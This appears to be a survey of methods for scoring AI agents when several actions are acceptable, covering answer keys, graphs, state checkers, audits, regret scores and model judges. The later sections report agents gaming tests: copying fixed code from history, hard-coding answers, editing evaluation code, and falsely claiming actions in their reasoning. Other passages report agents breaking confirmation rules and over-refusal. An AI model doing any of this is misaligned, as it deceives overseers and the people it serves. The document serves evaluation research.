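It also requires those actions to stay the same whether unexplored places turn out to be open or blocked. If they don't, or if the agent hasn't yet seen an object it needs, it accepts any exploring action, even looking in places where the object is very unlikely to be. In spot checks against an exhaustive search of the real environments, all 234 BabyAI states and all 63 TextWorld states matched.

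The obvious weakness is that shortest plans leave out valid routes that take longer. Let d(s) be the length of the shortest plan from state s. If an action leads to state s′, it adds this many steps:

extra steps = 1 + d(s′) − d(s)

Li and colleagues mostly accept actions that add zero steps. A more tolerant rule would allow one. Suppose the flight agent has a booking code and its shortest plan is to look up the reservation, search for earlier flights and change the booking:

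| First action | Steps needed in total | No extra steps allowed | One extra step allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the reservation | 3 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Looks up the customer | 4 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Asks about the date | 4 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Cancels the booking, then books again | 4 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Issues a refund | 4 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Ends the conversation | Goal out of reach | Rejected | Rejected |

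The strict rule accepts only the recorded action, so the planner adds nothing here. The tolerant rule accepts both look-ups and the question, but it also accepts the cancellation and the refund, because it counts only extra steps and these mistakes add few. The planner can separate these mistakes from acceptable actions only if someone specifies which actions to penalise or forbid. Even then, an action that does nothing adds exactly one step, so an agent could repeat it forever without making an error under the tolerant rule.

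Li and colleagues replayed the wrong choices of 14 fairly accurate systems to see their effects. The errors added at most one step in 86% to 90% of cases in ALFWorld, 77% to 84% in TextWorld and 42% to 56% in BabyAI, depending on whether the system had misread the situation. Allowing one extra step would therefore have made most of the errors in ALFWorld and TextWorld acceptable. However, 20% of the TextWorld errors that followed a misreading made the goal unreachable.

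A strict answer key distorts the scores of strong agents most, because they make few real mistakes. OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-6.1 sometimes answered every factual question about a state correctly and still chose an action outside the accepted set. Those choices turned out to be optimal 34% of the time in ALFWorld, 64% in BabyAI and 96% in TextWorld.

Planning also needs an exact model of what each action does, and nobody has one for a customer's replies. For the customer-service states, Li and colleagues instead took the accepted actions from successful attempts. GPT-6.1, the strongest system everywhere else, came last among the six strongest on these states. In some of them the accepted step was a tool call, usually to make a change that the customer had just confirmed. GPT-6.1 wrote to the customer instead in 16.7% of these cases and rechecked something with a read-only tool in another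 5.3%. Together, these accounted for 80% of its errors there. A reasonable grader might well accept both actions, although asking again may annoy a customer and rechecking wastes a moment.

### Merging recorded attempts into a graph

An evaluator can combine recordings of several people or agents attempting the same task into a graph. Its points represent states or actions, and its arrows represent the recorded steps between them. An agent can then start along one recorded route and continue along another.

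Scoring against graphs built from human demonstrations suits tasks that are hard to run live. *ElderBench* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 249 phone tasks collected from older adults in China. It runs 130 of them in live apps and scores the other 119 against such graphs. Those 119 involve payments, messages, ride-hailing, shopping and travel, where live tests could expose private information or give results that nobody could reproduce.

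A graph still rejects any valid route that no one recorded. Whether it accepts bad routes depends on what its points represent. If two routes meet in the same state, an agent can safely switch between them, provided the state includes everything that matters. If the routes share only an action, such as taking payment, switching can combine incompatible halves of two plans.

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WebGraphEval*, built graphs of actions from 4,768 attempts by six agents on the 812 tasks of WebArena, a benchmark of locally hosted websites. They used the graphs to analyse agents, but the method shows what it would take to make an answer key this way. A language model first rewrites each action in a standard form, so that "press Submit" becomes click(text='Submit', element='button'). A program then merges two actions if their similarity is at least 0.9, where:

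similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer action

This rule can make both kinds of error. Changing a button's label from "Submit" to "Send" changes five characters out of 38, so the similarity is 0.87 and the rule keeps the buttons separate, though they may do the same thing. Buttons labelled "3 May" and "4 May" differ by one character out of 37, so their similarity is 0.97 and the rule would merge two different travel dates.

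Even with this merging, only 5.6% of the points in the graphs combined several actions. There were 2,180 successful attempts, fewer than three per task, so another agent could easily take a good route that isn't in the graph.

The method also relies on model judges. One language model decided which attempts had succeeded, and Qian and colleagues label each arrow partly by how often the attempts containing it succeeded. An arrow is a "trap" if it is frequent and almost always precedes failure, and "critical" if it is rare and consistently precedes success. But successful attempts can include mistakes that the agent later corrected. A second model judged 18% to 27% of actions unnecessary, depending on the agent, and its labels matched people's 78% of the time.

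### Checking the final state

A checker that tests only the final state doesn't require a list of acceptable steps, but it does require working software that can be reset before each attempt. OSWorld checks files and application settings on a virtual computer, and WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks, checks particular fields in a company database. Software benchmarks run tests on the agent's code, and these tests can accept any program that behaves correctly.

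τ-bench's strict comparison of databases allows only one result, but an evaluator can test conditions instead. For the flight example, the conditions could be:

- The passenger has exactly one active reservation for the trip.
- It is on the right date and leaves earlier than the original flight.
- The fare rules allow the change.
- Nothing else in the database has changed, apart from any charge for the new flight.

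Both the seven o'clock and the nine o'clock flight meet these conditions. The last condition is easy to forget, but without it the agent could also cancel the passenger's return flight and still pass. Comparing complete databases catches such side effects automatically.

Both versions miss harm that leaves no trace in the final state. An agent might cancel the reservation and then restore it, or email the passenger's details to the wrong person. Some tasks also restrict the method, and the result may not show which method the agent used. Dong and colleagues give the example of a design task that requires a particular tool. A checker that examines only the finished object would credit an agent that used a different tool.

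### How often are recorded failures wrong?

Three audits from 2026 compared benchmark verdicts with what the agents had done. Besides the 10.7% of recorded failures where the checker had rejected valid work, Dong and colleagues found another 4.7% where the task was broken. That makes 23 wrong verdicts out of 150, or 15.3%. The rates differed a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Valid work rejected | Task broken | Unclear |
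|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench (questions about the live web) | 23 | 0 | 5 (21.7%) | 2 |
| VisualWebArena (web tasks that need images) | 23 | 3 (13.0%) | 0 | 2 |
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 (14.0%) | 2 (3.5%) | 0 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 (21.7%) | 0 | 0 |

WebArena's checker matches answers as text, and it failed an agent that had correctly listed five book recommendations. No grading rule could have prevented some failures in other benchmarks. AssistantBench's broken tasks were caused by search engines that returned errors or required the agent to prove it was human, and one OSWorld task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual computer that had no battery information.

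The 95% confidence interval is 10.4% to 22.0% for all wrong verdicts and 6.7% to 16.6% for rejected valid work. The figures for single benchmarks are much less certain. Calculated the same way, WorkArena's rate of rejecting valid work could be as high as 14%, and WebArena's could be anywhere from 10% to 42%. WorkArena may do well because its checks are better, or because filling in a form leaves less room for alternatives.

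These intervals don't account for disagreement among the reviewers. Two language models labelled every attempt, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The two groups gave the same verdict on 86% of these. The share of verdicts that seemed wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%, depending on the model or group. Without screenshots, one model found 8 cases of rejected valid work instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

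In *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, Gan, He and colleagues (2026) reviewed recorded failures on a 165-task version of WebArena. They ran GPT-5.5 in four set-ups, all with a component that keeps notes on progress. Two also gave the agent written guidance on how to do the tasks.

| Set-up | Recorded successes | Successes after review |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance, up to 15 steps | 49 | 58 |
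| Guidance, up to 15 steps | 49 | 61 |
| No guidance, up to 25 steps | 43 | 57 |
| Guidance, up to 25 steps | 51 | 63 |

The reviewers accepted equivalent wording, harmless extra text, a different order when the task hadn't specified one, and completed changes that the checker had missed. They didn't accept the agent's own claim to have finished. In one attempt, the agent entered the dates for a sales report but never ran the report, so the reviewers still counted it as a failure. Some corrections were less clear-cut, such as a valid result followed by a final command in the wrong format.

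In total, the review recovered 47 successes from 468 recorded failures, or 10%. That is close to the 10.7% that Dong and colleagues found across five benchmarks, and at the bottom of the plausible range for WebArena. But the share of recorded failures that were actually successes depends on the agent as well as the checker, because every failure recorded for an agent that never made a mistake would be wrong.

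The share of good attempts that the checker rejected is a more useful figure. Gan and colleagues ended with 239 successes, of which the checker had rejected 47, or about 20%, assuming that all the recorded successes were real. If that share stayed the same, a perfect agent would score only about 80%.

The errors also changed some comparisons. In the recorded scores, the agent without guidance had six fewer successes when given ten more steps, but after review the difference was one. At 15 steps, guidance made no difference in the recorded scores but added three successes in the corrected ones. That gain could easily be chance, since each set-up ran only once.

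The third audit is Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They looked for faults in the tasks themselves and found them in 25 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench:

- In nine tasks, the answer key conflicted with the airline's policy.
- In eight, the instructions were ambiguous. One customer wanted to cancel a reservation without specifying which one.
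- In eight, the database, a tool or the grading code was faulty.

Only the ambiguous tasks clearly have several acceptable results. In most of the others, the answer key was wrong or the software didn't work.

Kirgis and colleagues tested 13 models and measured how often each completed a task five times out of five. The average was 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, which implies 1.6% on the 25 faulty ones. Part of that gap arises because they began their search for faulty tasks with those that nearly every agent had failed. The results also don't show how well the agents would have done on repaired versions of the faulty tasks.

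Even careful reviewers disagree about which tasks are faulty. Cuadron and colleagues had flagged 24 of the same 50 tasks in a separate review, and the two reviews agreed on 41 of the 50. Language models flagged more tasks, 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The human reviewers had considered about a third of the tasks GPT-5 flagged to be sound.

### How often are recorded successes wrong?

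All three audits started from recorded failures, so their corrections could only raise the scores. To estimate an agent's true success rate, an evaluator needs the recorded success rate r, the share f of recorded failures that were really successes, and the share a of recorded successes that were really failures.

true success rate = r · (1 − a) + (1 − r) · f

The audits of WebArena-Lite and the five benchmarks estimate f but not a. In the best set-up that Gan and colleagues tested, the review raised the number of successes from 51 to 63. If 12 of the original 51 were wrongly counted as successes, the correct total would still be 51.

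The do-nothing agent that passed many of τ-bench's airline tasks is one reason to think that *a* isn't zero. Code tests can be lenient too. In SWE-bench, agents fix bugs in real software projects. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that the projects' maintainers would have refused to merge nearly half of the passing solutions it examined.

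Many of the objections concerned readability or the project's coding standards, which the tests don't measure. A solution rejected for those reasons may still have fixed the bug. It counts as a false acceptance only if the task was to write code that the project could use, rather than just to fix the bug.

Other cases are clearer. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples of agents that passed without doing the intended work:

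- On SWE-bench, agents found the future version of the code, with the bug already fixed, in the project's stored history.
- Some agents wrote programs that simply returned the expected answers.
- Asked to reproduce a figure from a scientific paper, an agent read the result in existing text files instead of running the analysis.
- Some agents changed the evaluation code so that it reported success.

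These examples show that false acceptances happen, but not how often. Builders can block some of them by deleting the project's history, hiding the tests or keeping the scoring code out of the agent's reach. To find the rest, someone has to read the trajectories of attempts that were scored as successful.

Such reviews matter more as agents improve. If an agent passes 95% of its tasks, false rejections can lower its score by at most five percentage points, but false acceptances could raise it by far more. If reviewers checked a random sample of 100 of the agent's recorded successes and found no false ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all its recorded successes were false.

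## Is a yes-or-no score enough when acceptable actions differ in quality?

A yes-or-no score gives all acceptable actions the same credit, even when some are better than others. For example, an agent that asks a passenger for a date it could have looked up gets the same score as an agent that looks it up. To capture the difference, an evaluator has to measure how good each action is.

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected result if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a specified policy. *What Makes a Good Move?* (2026) describes a direct way to estimate it for game-playing agents. For each candidate action, the evaluator restores the same saved state, takes the action, and lets one fixed policy choose the later moves up to a set limit. The estimate is the average gain in game score over several continuations.

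The regret of an action is how far it falls short of the best one:

regret(s, a) = the highest value of any action in s − Q(s, a)

An evaluator can then define the acceptable set by a tolerance, as all actions with a regret of at most τ. Suppose the result is whether the passenger ends up on a suitable earlier flight, and three of the six actions in the flight example have these success rates:

| First action | Success rate | Regret | Only the best accepted | Margin of 0.05 |
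|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the reservation | 0.90 | 0 | Accepted | Accepted |
| Asks about the date | 0.88 | 0.02 | Rejected | Accepted |
| Cancels the booking | 0.60 | 0.30 | Rejected | Rejected |

An agent that always asks about the date fails only two more passengers in a hundred than the best agent. If the score accepts only the best action, that agent would get zero, the same as an agent that always cancels. Accepting any action within 0.05 of the best includes both good actions and rejects the cancellation. The sets computed from shortest plans use the same kind of margin, counted in steps.

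### How wide should the margin be?

Tang, Modi and colleagues (2020), in *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, developed a way to learn such sets for medical treatment, where several doses of a drug may keep patients alive about equally often. They object to using the same margin for every patient. A margin of 0.05 gives up little when the best treatment offers a 90% chance of survival, but it could halve the patient's chance when the best treatment offers 10%. They instead accept an action if its value is at least 1 − ζ times that of the best action. With ζ = 0.05, the cut-offs for these two cases are 0.855 and 0.095.

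Small losses also add up over a long task. If each accepted action keeps at least 95% of the value still achievable, ten in a row guarantee only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of the original value. Tang and colleagues avoid this by calculating each action's value as if every later choice will be the worst accepted action. The whole sequence then keeps at least 95% of the original value, but the sets of accepted actions are smaller.

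### The cost of telling good actions apart

In practice, an evaluator estimates success rates from repeated runs. With n runs of each action, the standard error of the difference between 0.90 and 0.88 is:

√((0.90 · 0.10 + 0.88 · 0.12) / n)

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times this standard error, and shrinking it to the gap of 0.02 takes roughly 1,900 runs of each action. Even then, the evaluator has only about a 50% chance of detecting the difference. An 80% chance takes about 3,800 runs of each action. Telling 0.90 from 0.60 with the same 80% chance takes about 30 runs of each.

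A tolerance helps because the evaluator no longer has to know which of two good actions is better. But actions whose regret is close to the tolerance are hard to classify. An action with a success rate of 0.85 has a regret of exactly 0.05, which equals the tolerance, so no number of runs would settle whether its regret is above or below the limit.

Runs take a lot of compute when a language model has to continue the task. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, tested agents that repair faults in a simulated computer network, and estimated that valuing every action in their 30 test runs would take about 6,000 GPU-hours, even with only four continuations per state. *ProAct* (2026) reports that even a small language model took three to six seconds per step, so ProAct continues with random moves instead. In the puzzle game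 2048, random play produces over 1,000 continuations in less than three seconds, but the resulting value reflects how well a random player would do from that position.

Estimating an action's value from a single finished attempt doesn't work well either. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave models full recordings of household tasks and asked, for each action, whether the task would succeed after it. One model, JEV, scored actions that completed a subgoal only 0.05 higher than actions that changed nothing, because every action in a recording leads to the same known outcome. The gap grew to 0.36 when the question was whether the action had helped.

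### Why agreement on the best action can hide failure

With few runs, an evaluator may report only which action came out best and whether a second batch of runs picks the same winner. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, prove that this can't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Suppose one pair of actions has success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, and another has 0.2 and 0.1. If each action runs once, the possible results are:

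| Success rates | Only the first succeeds | Only the second succeeds | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 18% | 8% | 74% |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 18% | 8% | 74% |

The ties are mostly shared successes in the top row and shared failures in the bottom row. A record of winners doesn't show this difference, however many runs there are, but the average success rate does, at 0.85 for the top row and 0.15 for the bottom row.

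Xu and colleagues tested this on 12 saved states from RecoveryBench, a benchmark in which an agent takes over a task that has already gone wrong. Three versions of GPT-5.6 tried three ways to recover: retrying the step, verifying the current result, or replacing the agent. Each version tried each action eight times in each state, which makes 864 attempts. Half of the attempts picked the set of best actions, including ties, and the other half tested it. They ran a similar experiment on planning tasks, with two groups of 24 states. The table shows the second group:

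| Task and model | Agreement, one run per action | Agreement, four runs | Success, one run | Success, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecoveryBench, Luna | 85.4% | 66.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| RecoveryBench, Terra | 77.6% | 58.3% | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| RecoveryBench, Sol | 73.4% | 41.7% | 8.3% | 6.3% |
| Planning, Luna | 29.9% | 25.0% | 72.7% | 71.9% |
| Planning, Terra | 40.4% | 8.3% | 76.5% | 76.2% |
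| Planning, Sol | 49.7% | 45.8% | 80.8% | 82.5% |

On RecoveryBench with one run per action, Luna's batches agreed only when every attempt in both batches had failed. Choosing models and actions by agreement gave a success rate of 1.3%, while choosing by average result gave 6.5%. These low rates are weak evidence about the recovery actions themselves, since only 364 of the 864 attempts reached the benchmark's verifier. Most of the others failed because the model didn't follow the required procedure.

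In the planning tasks, Terra's agreement fell by four fifths as the number of runs grew, while its success rate hardly changed. More runs break ties between actions that are about equally good, so different actions come out best in different batches.

Xu and colleagues found that allowing a tolerance didn't reliably help. They ran each action four times and counted every action within 5% of the score range as a winner. This raised Terra's agreement from two states to six in one group of 24, but lowered it from four to three in the other. With so few runs, the estimates are too noisy to show which actions are within the margin.

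### When experiments give only noisy evidence

Sometimes nobody can directly observe whether a decision was right. For example, when a coding agent changes a program to make it faster, it can be hard to tell whether the change helped because running times vary from one test to the next. In *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth*, Cho, Lindon and Kallus (2026) define an agent's quality as a weighted sum of its correct decisions, such as the share of its changes that were real improvements. They calculate bounds on that quality without labelling any decision as right or wrong.

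Their measure of evidence is the e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if a given hypothesis is true, so a large e-value is evidence against the hypothesis. Unlike ordinary p-values, e-values stay valid if the experimenter stops as soon as the evidence looks clear, and they can be combined even when one decision depends on the results of earlier ones.

In a simple version of their upper bound, each decision has one e-value, e, which measures evidence against the hypothesis that the decision was correct. The decision counts as 2 − e, or as zero if e is above 2. A correct decision has an average e of at most 1, so it counts as at least 1 on average, and an incorrect decision never counts as less than zero. So the average total is at least the true number of correct decisions. With e-values of 1, 0.5 and 4, three decisions count as 1, 1.5 and 0, so the estimated upper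 bound is 2.5 correct decisions out of 3. The full method also uses evidence against the hypothesis that the decision was wrong, and it gives a lower bound too.

Cho and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 to propose up to 50 changes each to speed up NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. They timed each change against the previous version on 10 to 150 generated networks, stopping early if the evidence became strong. They counted a change as correct if it cut the running time by at least a chosen percentage.

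At a threshold of 5%, the estimated lower bound on the share of correct changes was about 0.15 for Opus, above the upper bound of 0.11 for Haiku. This comparison is only suggestive, because the bounds hold on average and aren't confidence limits, and each agent ran only once. The separate 90% confidence intervals excluded zero for both agents even at a threshold of 10%.

Each threshold gives a yes-or-no score, but Cho and colleagues report results for a range of thresholds. Someone who cares only about large improvements can use the results for a different threshold than someone who would accept any improvement.

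### For and against graded scores

A graded score, such as average regret, reflects how much actions differ in quality. Under a yes-or-no score, cancelling the booking and ending the conversation are equally wrong, even though the agent can often repair the cancellation. A graded score also avoids a cutoff where an action worth 0.851 passes and one worth 0.849 fails.

But an action's value depends on which model continues after it. Labarta and colleagues took 102 actions by Qwen3-14B that had either repaired part of the network or broken something, and had the same model continue from the states before and after each one. The estimated value didn't change for any of the 19 harmful actions. In most cases the model was going to fail anyway, so further damage didn't affect its chances. Across ten models, the share of states from which the model went on to repair the network ranged from 4% to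 52%.

A very capable continuing agent causes the opposite problem. If it rebooked passengers so reliably that cancelling first had a value of 0.87, a margin of 0.05 would accept the cancellation.

Labarta and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with perfect play, as chess programs do when they rate human moves. An action's score is minus the number of extra steps it adds, counted as with shortest plans except that only repairs are necessary steps. A useful repair scores 0, an action that changes nothing scores −1, and one that breaks something scores −2 or less. The score doesn't depend on the agent's skill, but it gives no credit for gathering information. About half of the agents' actions only inspected the network, and even an inspection that reveals the fault scores −1, the same as a wasted turn. Both look-ups in the flight example would also score −1.

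Value also depends on whose interests are counted. A passenger may want the earliest seat while the airline wants to sell a more expensive one, and people can disagree about how much weight each interest deserves, just as raters disagree about which actions are acceptable. Tang and colleagues measure only survival, which leaves out side effects and patients' preferences. They address this by letting the clinician or patient choose among the near-equal treatments.

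### Checking permission before value

The most serious objection is that a high payoff can outweigh a broken rule. Suppose the airline requires the passenger's confirmation before any change. Changing the booking immediately succeeds 97% of the time. Asking for confirmation succeeds 90% of the time, because some passengers never reply, and explaining the price difference before asking succeeds 88% of the time. With a margin of 0.05 below the best action, the cut-off is 0.92, so the only accepted action is changing the booking immediately, which the airline forbids.

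Subtracting a penalty for breaking the rule helps only if the penalty is big enough. With a penalty of 0.05, the forbidden change scores 0.92, which is still the highest. A penalty of 0.10 puts it last here, but it would score highest again wherever asking succeeded only 80% of the time. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) argue in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that there is generally no straightforward way to express with a single reward that one goal always comes before another. Their methods rank the goals, so the agent keeps the actions that are within a small tolerance of the best on the first goal, then compares them on the second.

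Scoring should therefore remove forbidden actions first, then measure regret against the best permitted action. Asking for confirmation then has a regret of zero and explaining the price first has a regret of 0.02, so both are acceptable within a margin of 0.05. The later actions used to estimate each action's value should also follow the rules. Otherwise, a harmless look-up could get a high value because it leads to a forbidden change.

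Some benchmarks already apply the permission check to whole attempts. *ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) gives credit only if the agent completes the task without breaking any policy. Three early web agents completed 24.3% of tasks on average, but only 15.0% without a violation. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) reports success with and without this condition, and counts a violation only if the forbidden change took effect. A forbidden change that the software blocked doesn't count, which is reasonable for measuring harm but hides an agent's willingness to break the rules.

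How much checking for rule violations changes a score depends on the agent and on how the evaluator reads the rules. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found that 52 of 239 passing runs on τ²-bench's retail tasks had broken a rule, mostly by making a second change after a single "yes" from the customer. Of all retail runs, 52.4% passed and 41.0% passed without a violation. The latter figure rises to 47.1% if one confirmation may cover several announced changes. On the airline tasks, 39.2% of runs passed, and 32.4% or 35.6% passed without a violation, depending on the reading. In *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026), by contrast, 95% to 99% of successful airline runs broke no rule, because a forbidden change often leaves the database in the wrong state and fails the task anyway.

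Putting permission first can lead to a bad result when a rule doesn't suit an unusual case. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, accepts that risk for a short list of rules against extreme harms, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. It calls these rules "filters on the space of acceptable actions" and lets no benefit outweigh them, but it leaves most other decisions to judgement. An airline could similarly treat its confirmation rule as absolute and weigh its advice on tone against other considerations.

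Anthropic notes that refusing to act never breaks those constraints, though excessive refusal has its own drawbacks. A score that checked only permission would give full marks to an airline agent that refused every request. Measuring regret after the permission check reveals the problem, because refusing has a value of zero when a permitted action would have succeeded 90% of the time.

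## Does a model judge solve the problem?

The methods so far need an answer key, a simulator or software that the evaluator can reset, but often none of these exists. A model judge needs only a description of the situation and of what the agent did. It has to decide whether an action a belongs to the acceptable set A∗(s), which nobody has written down.

In the flight example, a judge can accept the question about the date even if the answer key doesn't list it, because it can infer that the agent needs the date. But it might also accept the cancellation, on the grounds that the old booking must be cancelled eventually. A judge can make both false rejections and false acceptances, and how often it makes each error depends partly on what the evaluator gives it.

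### Three ways to set up a judge

Without a reference, the judge gets only the passenger's request, the airline's policy, the conversation so far and the agent's action, so it won't reject the customer look-up just for differing from a recorded action. The greater danger is that it will accept a wrong action, since nothing shows it which details matter.

A reference can supply some of that information. If the judge uses the recorded reservation look-up as an example of good work, it may accept the customer look-up as equally useful. But a judge that treats the recording as the only correct answer will make the same false rejections as step matching.

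A rubric lists properties that an action must have and must not have. For this passenger, it could require the action to obtain information needed for the change, and forbid changing or cancelling anything before the passenger confirms. All three acceptable actions meet these conditions, and all three mistakes fail at least one. But a badly written rubric can produce wrong scores even when the judge applies it accurately. For example, a rubric that required the agent to open the reservation first would rule out the other two acceptable actions.

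Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested all three set-ups with decision models, which answer yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions with probabilities instead of writing text. The table shows how often a small one, Kev-4B, picked the best of four responses on RewardBench 2, where guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Kind of task | No reference | Checklist | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
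| Mathematics | 45% | 73% | 80% |
| Facts | 47% | 62% | 67% |
| Safety | 57% | 78% | 95% |
| Focus (staying on topic) | 93% | 92% | 70% |
| Following precise instructions | 45% | 50% | 28% |

The reference helped most where there was essentially one right answer or one right kind of response. It made judging worse where good responses could differ, and with it the judge did barely better than guessing on precise instructions. However, these results come from a strict use of a reference, in which GPT-5.6 wrote one short answer per question and Kev-4B had to decide whether each response's final answer agreed with it.

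The checklist was safer, but stronger judges gained little from it. Among the five best of the 14 decision models, only one improved significantly with the checklist, and only on one benchmark.

*iPrefBench* (2026) tests how well phone agents suit a particular user's preferences, and judges them with a rubric. On 100 trajectories, the judge's results matched a human annotator's on 95.7% of the individual criteria and 97.0% of the overall results. The benchmark also checks whether the agent asked the user for the information it needed, and counts unnecessary requests, which is a sensible way to grade the question about the date.

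The judge must also see the steps that matter. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, so the right verdict on each of the 400 trajectories was known. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, even when the fault had left the reply unchanged.

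The judge flagged clean runs just as often, because its input was exactly the same for the faulty run as for the clean one, so that result only looks like partial success. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the flag rate on the clean runs from the rate on the faulty ones, which gives zero here. The difference rose to 0.69 when the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply, and to 1.00, the highest possible, when it was told to check each step.

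### How accurate are judges of agents?

Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, had experts review 1,302 trajectories from four web agents on five benchmarks, then compared 12 judges with the experts. They report precision, the share of accepted attempts that really succeeded, and recall, the share of real successes that the grader accepted. The false rejection rate is 1 minus the recall. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of successes that a grader reports for each real one:

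| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes reported per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 140 |
| NNetNav (Llama 3.3 with summaries of each step) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 157 |

The rules missed nearly half of the successes. The judges found most of them but also accepted many failures, and none of the 12 reached a precision of 70%.

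Both kinds of grader also ranked two agents in the wrong order on WebArena. The experts found that the GPT-4o agent completed 42.3% of tasks and the Qwen2.5-VL agent 33.3%. The rules put the Qwen agent ahead, 29.5% to 25.6%, and so did the GPT-4o judge, 52.6% to 50.0%. Bias toward its own model can't explain the judge's mistake, because the judge overrated the Qwen agent more than the GPT-4o agent.

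Many false acceptances occurred because the judge relied on the agent's own account. In one attempt, an agent wrote in its reasoning that it had applied a search filter when it hadn't, and the judge repeated the claim. In another, the user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent put it in the shopping cart and stopped, but the judge wrote in its explanation that the agent had bought it.

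Xue and colleagues developed WebJudge to avoid this by relying on screenshots. A language model first lists the key requirements of the task. It then scores each screenshot for relevance from 1 to 5 and keeps the most relevant ones. Finally, it uses the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. WebJudge leaves out the agent's final reply, which often contained false claims.

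Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on Online-Mind2Web, their set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments on 85.7% of attempts by six agents. Its success rates differed from the human ones by 3.8 percentage points on average, but the difference varied by agent. Human judges found that OpenAI's Operator completed 61.3% of tasks and Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. WebJudge's figures were 58.3% and 47.3%, which widened the gap between the two agents from 5 to 11 percentage points.

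On AgentRewardBench, the same judge reached 82.0% precision, close to that of the rules, but it was now stricter than the experts. It put the Claude 3.7 agent's success rate on WebArena at 33.3%, while the experts put it at 55.1%.

Judges from 2026 seem to have the same fault. On 292 of the AgentRewardBench trajectories, Subramanian found that Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 had precisions of 77% to 89% but recalls of only 35% to 65%. These figures imply that each judge reported at most 84 successes for every 100 real ones. The newer judges may be stricter, or the different prompts may explain some of the change.

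The same judges were much better at ranking attempts than at classifying them as successes or failures. Given one successful and one failed attempt, Opus 5.5 gave the successful one a higher probability of success 93% of the time, GPT-5.6 with reasoning 92%, and Haiku 5.5 87%. An evaluator could probably recover many of the successes the judges rejected by lowering the probability needed for acceptance, but would need some attempts with known results to choose the cut-off.

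*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 combinations of judging method and model on 931 phone trajectories. Accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%. Pairs of human annotators agreed on 88.4% of the trajectories before discussing them, so some of the best judges' errors may be on unclear cases. A simple method that gave the model a sample of screenshots matched or nearly matched the accuracy of more elaborate ones.

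Among the trajectories that at least four of five methods misjudged, there were 30 false rejections and 18 false acceptances with GPT-5-mini as the model, and 7 false rejections and 71 false acceptances with Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Many of those 71 were attempts that were incomplete or broke a condition of the task. In nine of GPT-5-mini's cases, the judge failed to recognise an unfamiliar but valid form of success, the kind of error that using a judge instead of an answer key is supposed to prevent.

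### Biases that matter when many answers are valid

Model judges tend to give high scores when they rate a single response without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 open models score a better and a worse response to each of 5,000 prompts. On a ten-point scale, the better responses usually got more than 8, but two of the strongest judges gave even the worse ones an average between 7 and 8. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B scored the better response higher in half of the pairs and gave both responses the same score in 42%. An evaluator who accepted everything above the middle of the scale would accept most of the worse responses.

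Scores also vary when the same judge scores the same response again. Over ten runs with some randomness, the most consistent models gave their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. Girrbach and colleagues suggest averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. This method gives the same result every time and breaks most ties, and it improved accuracy on pairs of responses by up to five percentage points.

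Repeating the judgment can reduce random variation, but not an error that the judge makes every time. When Xue and colleagues ran WebJudge three times with GPT-4o, the agents' success rates had an average standard deviation of 1.1 points across runs but differed from the rates from human grading by an average of 7.8 points. Adding other judges may not help much either. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors in training, reports that nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth about two independent votes.

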